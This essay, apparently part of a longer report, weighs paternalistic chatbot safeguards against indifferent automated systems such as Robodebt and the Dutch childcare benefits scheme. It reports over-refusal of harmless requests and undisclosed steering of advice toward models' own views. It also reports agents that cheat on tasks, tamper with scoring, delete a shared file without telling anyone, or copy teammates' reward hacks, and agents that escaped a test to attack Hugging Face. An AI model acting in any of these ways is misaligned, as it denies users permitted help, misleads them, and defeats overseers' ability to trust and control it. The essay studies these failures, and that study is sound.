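A paternalistic system overrides people for their own good, unlike flattering chatbots and addictive feeds, which give people what they respond to. Since 2025, as families have sued over suicides and delusions, OpenAI has added several safeguards that can override users in this way. The natural comparison is with a neutral system that answers the same request without watching over the user.

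### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is risky but might hold, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think clearly.

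Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist interferes only if a person's choice isn't really his own, perhaps because he is confused or misinformed. If that is unclear, she may stop him just long enough to find out. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop a person who knows the facts and has made up his mind. Feinberg defended soft paternalism, and he wanted better evidence that a choice was voluntary if it risked grave or permanent harm.

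Gerald Dworkin illustrates the difference between soft and hard paternalism with a man who starts to cross a bridge he knows is unsafe because he wants to die. A soft paternalist has to let him cross, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how long he can safely fast. A soft paternalist would want it to mention the dangers, perhaps ask about his health, and then answer. A hard paternalist might want it to withhold the answer even from a healthy adult who understood the risks. The chatbot is in a worse position to judge than Mill's bystander, because it can't see the man and may have only one sentence from him. If it is too sure of its own judgment, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, it will treat too many choices as mistakes.

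### Refusing harmless requests

The simplest way to override someone is to refuse their request. Developers train models on examples of requests to turn down, and some add a separate classifier that can block a message. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request.

How often models refuse safe questions depends heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Both sets consist of questions that sound alarming, so neither rate measures how often an ordinary user is refused.

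Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reports very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but with "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the standing instructions in its own app. A model can evidently improve on over-refusal while getting worse at handling these conversations.

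Many refusals protect someone other than the user, so they aren't paternalistic. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biology prompts to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one set of tests, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. These safeguards can hinder a biologist's work for the sake of other people's safety. Whether or not that is justified, Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply, because he allowed interference to prevent harm to others. The published over-refusal rates count both kinds of refusal together, so they overstate how often models refuse people for their own good.

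### Distress, age and alerts

OpenAI's other safeguards depend on guesses about the person. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. The user can keep talking but hasn't chosen the model that answers. OpenAI also trains its models to refer people in crisis to helplines.

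Age prediction affects the whole account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, or can't determine their age, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting. Adults can remove the limits by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company.

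Few people object to protecting children from their own choices, but the system first has to identify the children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. The system also mistakes minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that this happened at times to about 12% of minors. With around 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but also put more adults in teen mode.

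Some safeguards notify someone else about a user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress, and OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that in rare cases the company might involve the police for users under 18.

Adults can nominate a friend or relative to receive alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

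1. An automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

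The user agreed to this in advance and can remove the contact at any time, so it is not hard paternalism. An alert may be unwelcome on the night it goes out, but it follows a decision the user made when calmer.

### Seven false alarms for each real one

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

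Conditions this rare are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose human reviewers then confirm 95% of the real cases and, by mistake, 5% of the false alarms.

| Per million users | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| The detector flags | 1,425 | 9,985 |
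| Reviewers confirm | 1,354 | 499 |

The detector flags 11,410 people, but only 1,425 of them, about one in eight, are at risk. It correctly clears 99% of the people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. If only 0.05% of users were at risk, about one in 22 flagged people would be a real case. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its estimates a great deal.

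Human review helps a lot in this example. Nearly three in four of the confirmed cases are real, though the number of people missed rises from 75 to 146. But ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so the detector would send reviewers more than 11 million cases a week, too many for a small team to read. In practice the detector has to be much stricter, or cover far fewer people, as Trusted Contact does.

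Whether seven false alarms for each real one are too many depends on how the system responds. The response does more good than harm if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it hurts someone who was fine. Showing a helpline number probably passes this test, because a false alarm wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation. Sending the conversation to a stricter model does more harm when the alarm is false. For instance, a novelist writing a death scene might get a lecture on coping strategies.

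A message to a relative can't be taken back, and it can do lasting damage if that relative is the reason for the distress. A police visit could end in a locked ward or a violent encounter. People who hear of such cases may also stop telling the chatbot how they feel, which would prevent the system from detecting their distress.

A system that never checked for distress would raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 1,500 people at risk instead of 75. Checking is almost certainly better if the only response to an alarm is a helpline number, but it might do more harm than not checking if every alarm leads to a police visit.

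### What is known about the results

Most of the published results are about the quality of replies. OpenAI says in the same announcement that clinicians judged 630 replies from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. It also estimates that such answers fell by 65% in actual use. Across the mental health topics they judged, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about the right reply. The improvement is large, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer people went on to hurt themselves.

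*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found serious gaps in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. The institute's staff sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that they thought it should have made. Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

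Parental alerts also failed. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The system may wait for more evidence to reduce false alarms, but a child in sudden danger has no such history. The institute worries that parents will trust the alerts. If they watch less closely as a result, a system that rarely sends alerts could leave the child worse off than having no system.

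There is some evidence that people at risk want this kind of help. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes focus groups in which people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. But getting people to sign up is difficult. NPR's reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned there, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which could stop them from naming a contact.

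### Noticing a problem and giving way

A model can also identify a user as vulnerable, express concern and then do what the user asked. For *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) wrote three scripts in which a distressed user who has turned thirty asks for something that might win other people's respect: a luxury bag in one, a famous partner in another, and in the third a slimmer body through appetite suppressants and perhaps surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on three models in March 2026.

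| Model | Replies that said this wouldn't solve the problem | Replies that helped the user pursue it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee considers the GPT and Grok pattern a failure and calls it adaptive capitulation. The reply includes agreement that the world is unkind and a warning that a bag won't help, followed by a recommendation of what to buy.

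For the bag, this looks fairly close to what Feinberg would want, because an adult may spend money unwisely, the user has heard the model's opinion, and the bag can be returned. Claude was nearer to hard paternalism. It gave no shopping advice and asked roughly four questions per reply, so a user who still wanted a bag got no help buying one. Surgery and appetite suppressants are riskier and harder to undo, so Feinberg's standard would require more checking first. GPT and Grok helped with those in every run.

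The 900 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem. Lee set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the results are closer to three cases per model than to 300. No real person received the replies, and the study can't show which approach would have left the user better off. Lee proposes an untested compromise in which the model supports the user, adds one remark pointing to another source of self-worth, and doesn't argue with the goal.

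### Advice that leans toward the model's opinion

People can see a refusal and object to it, but they may not notice when a model tilts its advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether to report a colleague's mistake. Each model first had to choose a side. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through.

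Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the first model had chosen. The average of the scores for users who agree with the model and users who disagree measures the effect of the model's opinion on its replies, and half the difference measures the effect of the user's opinion. If the reply to a user who agrees scores +3 and the reply to one who disagrees scores +1, the model's opinion has an effect of 2 and the user's has an effect of 1.

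When simply asked to argue for one side, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength. Their own opinions showed when they helped someone think something through. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when they had chosen the opposite side, and 16% of the time when they had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view.

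Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 1% for Grok 4.6. On public policy, Sonnet reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies, while Grok pushed its own position. All six models pushed much harder on moral dilemmas than on policy.

Pradhan and colleagues also studied three open-weight models. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the model agreed with the user. When the researchers pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models. The same push barely changed the models' arguments for an assigned side, so the opinion seems to shape the advice only in some kinds of conversation.

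This may not be paternalism, because nothing suggests that the models were acting for the user's good. Criticism can be useful, and a chatbot that never offered any would be sycophantic. But a model may treat two people with the same question differently depending on what it would have picked, which is worrying. The study measured replies and did not test whether anyone changed their mind. The models' "opinions" are just the answers they gave when forced to choose.

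### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Researchers have followed participants in an older programme of well-meant help for decades, which nobody has done with chatbot users. In the late 1930s, the physician Richard Cabot set up a project in two Massachusetts cities to keep boys out of trouble. Staff paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which one would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the families, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp. The other boys got nothing from the programme, so the study compares the programme with no programme at all.

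Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years later and published the results in 1978 as *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects*. Each group had 253 men, and roughly equal numbers in each had criminal records. But among those with a record, 78% of the treated men had committed at least one more crime, compared with 67% of the untreated men. The treated men also showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger. Yet about two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questions said the programme had helped them.

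McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few could have differed by chance, but the treated men did worse on every outcome that differed significantly. She later found the harm only among boys whose families had cooperated with the programme. In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin found it mainly among boys who had been to summer camp more than once, and suggested that these boys had encouraged one another's bad behaviour.

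A later follow-up did not confirm one of the worst findings. Welsh and colleagues (2019) traced almost all of the men, most of whom had died by then, and found no significant difference in how long the two groups had lived. It is therefore uncertain how much harm the programme did, and why, but there is still no sign that it achieved what Cabot hoped.

The study shows that gratitude can be a very misleading measure of whether help worked. If Cabot had judged the programme by whether the boys approved of it, he would have expanded it. But the counsellors were people working in the 1940s, so the findings may not apply to chatbots, and the study offers little evidence about which kinds of advice are harmful.

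### Does consent answer the objection?

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode, which is open to the objection that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. They reply that users could switch the mode off at any time, and that whenever the assistant challenged a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's stated goals. Laukkonen and colleagues also rely on consent, and would let people choose a system that just follows instructions.

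Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. In a well-being mode, the assistant might point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help before pushing any harder.

This answers the charge of hard paternalism as long as the user can say no. An assistant that argues and then does as it's told has only given advice. But the same freedom limits the protection, because a man might turn on a challenging mode when he is well and turn it off during a manic episode, just before he spends his savings. If the company stops him from turning it off, it is overriding him again. A short delay might count as soft paternalism, but somebody would have to judge whether his choice was voluntary,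 and could make the same errors as the crisis detector.

An assistant's stated reasons help only if they are its real ones. It could tell a woman that leaving her job conflicts with her goal of financial security, when it really disagrees with her choice and would have found some objection anyway. Pradhan and colleagues found that most of the critical replies they collected gave no hint of the model's own view. They think developers could train models to disclose that view, but cite evidence that telling people a system is sycophantic doesn't reliably reduce its influence.

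Consent also doesn't guarantee that help works. The Cambridge-Somerville boys who did worse were those whose families cooperated. Anderson and colleagues propose following up with users days or weeks later, partly with standard questionnaires about life satisfaction. That is better than a rating at the end of a chat, but McCord's men might have given glowing answers to a questionnaire too. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some of the people who sign up to the ordinary assistant and comparing the two groups' outcomes.

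Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can still steer people. Their argument also doesn't cover most of the safeguards already in use, such as age prediction or switching a conversation to a stricter model, because nobody opts in to them. An adult can correct a wrong guess about her age if she is willing to send a selfie, but a teenager can't take back a message the system has sent to a parent.

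## What harm have indifferent systems done?

The earlier comparisons were mostly between misdirected care and mild indifference, such as a chronological feed or an assistant that just answers the question. Other indifferent systems have done much more harm. Governments and companies have used software to recover money, select people for fraud checks or finish a task, and it has already hurt hundreds of thousands of people whose welfare was not part of its goal. This harm is far smaller than the extinction that some writers expect from an indifferent superintelligence.

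### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began an automated search, later known as Robodebt, for overpaid welfare benefits. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, describes it as a budget measure meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The software, which did not learn from data, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

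Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so averaging income over the year could produce a debt the person didn't owe. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. She is entitled to the full amount for 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. But her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only A$100. The scheme would calculate her entitlement as A$1,300 and bill her for the other A$5,200.

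Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. An expert witness to the commission pointed out in The Conversation that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Until Robodebt, staff usually tried to get pay records from an employer before raising a debt. The scheme saved money by dropping that step and leaving recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It was much more likely than the older checks to raise debts against people who owed nothing.

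Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), it wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but income averaging couldn't show which ones. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

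The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Members of an appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the method against everyone else. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" and found it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in the scheme's legality.

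The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That September, parliament exempted the new payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, compensation for a false welfare debt could have counted as income and reduced the person's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the plan.

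### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and recovers the money if a claim is wrong. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score claims for the risk of being incorrect, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials received no explanation of why a claim had a high score.

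The penalty for a mistake was often ruinous. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies, and stopped payments to their customers, without relying on the risk score. The model is therefore only partly to blame, because it affected which parents came under suspicion but people had decided how those parents would be treated.

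Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in a 2017 report. The same year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's lawyers, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

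The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had also paid compensation of €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents it had wrongly recognised as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not reclaim the money, which totals at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the wrongful payments, and the extra cases delayed help for parents the authority really had wronged. This part of the scandal is closer to misdirected care, because a programme intended to help people used a poor test of who needed help.

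Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as illness. One of the two routes is a foundation, which was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. It needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a parliamentary question by Moinat (2026), cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes up a claim. By October the government expected to miss the target, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

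The authority's demands on parents also affected their children. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) describes a case in which a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm to the children of one affected parent. Some affected families had children taken into care. The authorities promised to reassess all of those cases but are not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). It is hard to tell how many of these removals the scandal caused. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely on average.

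### Health insurance and health costs

American insurers have used software to limit what they pay for. In 2023, the news site STAT reported on nH Predict, a UnitedHealth subsidiary's tool for estimating how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. Managers had told staff to keep patients' stays close to the estimate. Families sued that November, alleging that UnitedHealth cut off care their relatives still needed. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage.

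The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, if 100,000 people were denied care, about 200 would appeal and more than 180 would win. That suggests many denials were wrong, but the error rate among the other 99,800 could be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

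Doctors can sign a denial without considering the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

A different health algorithm is harder to classify. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for consideration, Black patients had about 26% more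 chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The programme counts as misdirected care under the rule adopted at the start, because its designers used cost to stand for need. But the harm resembles that of an indifferent system, since it fell on people the programme passed over. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting a combination of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%.

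### Agents that finish the task

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can harm the people they work for. Developers train them partly by rewarding completed tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The reward may not depend on what happens to the user's other files or to anyone else who uses the machine.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes an incident a developer reported in September 2026. While repairing software that analyses stock options, he asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to copy the files, fix the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of his 11 tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test area containing 614 folders that were pointers to the original files. It followed the pointers while clearing the area and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored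 history he would have needed to restore them. It then told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

This looks more like incompetence than disregard, because the agent failed to recognise the pointers and reported the damage as soon as it finished. Other users blamed the developer for not having proper backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a similar case from that April, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised.

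Agents can also disregard people without misunderstanding anything. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which can mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

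The table gives results for some of the 20 models tested, from Faisal and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

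The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent cheating. The tracker also gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0%, close to its cheating rate. The two scores come from different tests, so they don't show that the model is equally prone to both.

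How often agents cheat also depends on what they have been told and seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The share rose to 94% after agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

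Indifferent systems can also harm strangers. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

Nobody knows how common such damage is in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, including 622 about destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 41% as involving no real damage. The reports are unverified and come mostly from places where programmers gather. The most common label was overeagerness, at 43%, and some of those agents may have been trying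 too hard to help.

### People the goal leaves out

The goals of these systems were defined in terms of debts, risk scores, days of care and finished tasks. Money recovered from a wrongly accused student still counted toward the goal, and the effect on the team that lost its file wasn't measured. This matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimizing for a goal comes at the expense of whatever the goal omits.

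The people harmed usually know something is wrong, because they get a bill for money they don't owe or find a folder empty. They have reason to complain, unlike someone who enjoyed a flattering reply, and much of the evidence about Robodebt and the Dutch scandal began with such complaints. But the people who could have stopped either scheme heard the warnings and carried on.

People harmed by indifferent systems don't always know it. A Dutch parent knew about the debt but not about the risk score, and a hospital patient had no way of knowing that a healthier person had taken her place in a programme. A programmer whose agent has cheated on the tests may think the work is done. Harms that people notice are more likely to become scandals, so the known cases may make indifference look easier to detect than it is. When software rejects a woman's job application before anyone reads it, she may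 assume that someone else was better qualified.

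## Which kind of failure is noticed sooner and undone more easily?

A failure that people notice sooner is not always easier to stop. Misdirected care seems harder to notice than indifference, because the people it harms may enjoy it. But OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, an example of misdirected care, within days. The Australian government kept Robodebt, an example of indifference, going for about three years after the public had noticed the problem.

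### Six cases compared

The table covers three cases of misdirected care, followed by three of indifference.

| Case | Time to public alarm | Time to reversal | What remained unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Two or three days | About five days | Whatever users did on its advice |
| Facebook's feed change, 2018 | Over three years, when the press published internal documents | Partial, after about two years | Any lasting change in what parties and publishers post |
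| ChatGPT's switching of distressed users to another model, 2025 | About four weeks | None announced | Unknown, as OpenAI has published no count of users wrongly switched |
| Robodebt, from 2015 | A year or more | About four years | Years of distress, and deaths that families link to the debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | About four years | About six years for the all-or-nothing rule | Many parents still awaiting compensation in late 2026 |
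| Coding agent that deleted files, 2026 | Minutes, for the owner | None, as the agent had finished | 48,218 files and their stored history |

The third row may not be a failure, since nobody has measured whether the switching helps. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI announced the switching on 2 September 2025. On 27 September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could happen mid-conversation.

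Each kind of failure includes one case that was noticed within days and one that took years. OpenAI could easily reverse the April update because it had an older version to restore and little to lose by doing so. To undo their failures, Facebook would have had to accept a lower score on its own metric, and the two governments would have had to give up money.

A failure that is quickly reversed can still harm many people. If the April update harmed one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, it harmed 50,000 people in five days, or 10,000 a day. Robodebt raised debts against more than 400,000 people over about four years, or roughly 270 a day, though a false debt is probably worse than most bad advice.

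Six cases can't settle which kind of failure is easier to undo. They are also a biased sample, because all of them became public.

### Whether people notice flattery

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 24 students two faulty machine learning programs to fix. The students worked on one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot but rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When asked whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots, only seven described anything like excessive agreement. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 said they had noticed none. One student blamed a poor result on their own uninformed questions.

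People are much better at noticing flattery when researchers ask them about it directly. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots that the researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and the average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of a more sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. But people answering questions about flattery know to look for it, and the students were busy with a difficult task.

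Some people devise their own tests for sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had proposed deliberately bad business ideas and watched ChatGPT endorse them. Others had put the same question to a competitor's model or pretended to be someone else. One user lost all motivation for a project after learning that ChatGPT's praise had been routine.

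By a rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about flattery and related behaviour, and about 9% was negative. People who welcomed it were often dealing with trauma or isolation. The study covered people who were already discussing flattery, so it can't show how many users never notice it.

Even people who notice flattery may not be able to correct for it. A user can discount flattery if the chatbot adds the same amount to everything, as in the explanation Conlon and Schwardmann offered for their results. But *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a flattering chatbot can make delusions more likely even if the user is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies.

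Knowing a chatbot's strategy doesn't always help its users. Suppose 100 people have business ideas, 30 of which are good, and each person will quit their job if their idea is at least 50% likely to be good. An honest chatbot praises only the 30 good ideas, while a flattering one also praises 30 of the 70 bad ones. Users who know this can calculate that an idea praised by the flattering chatbot has a 50% chance of being good, so all 60 people whose ideas it praises quit, twice as many as with the honest chatbot.

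### Detecting flattery automatically

Software could warn people about flattery they miss, but it does not yet detect flattery very well. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. If a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, they asked again in a new conversation and stated the opposite preference. The models reversed their answers between 5% and 56% of the time, and more capable models generally did so less often.

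The researchers then trained detectors to recognise these reversals from the reply alone. On average, the best standard detector scored a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 70% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. The human ratings above would get about 95% on the same measure, but those people had an easier task because they had talked to the chatbots themselves, whereas Jiang and colleagues had told the models not to open a reply by mentioning the user's preference.

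New models make detection harder. Detectors trained on one company's models averaged 67% on those models and 60% on other companies' models. Training a detector on nine open models together raised the score to 79% on GPT models it had never seen. But the standard detectors did little better than chance on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models tested.

Users can run a simpler check by asking the same question in two separate conversations and stating their preference in only one. If the answer changes, the cause is probably flattery. The researchers labelled their data in roughly this way, but the check only helps users who are already suspicious.

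### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

A flattering system can also be hard to withdraw because its users may defend it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. The company said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", though it presented the change mainly as an upgrade. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5.

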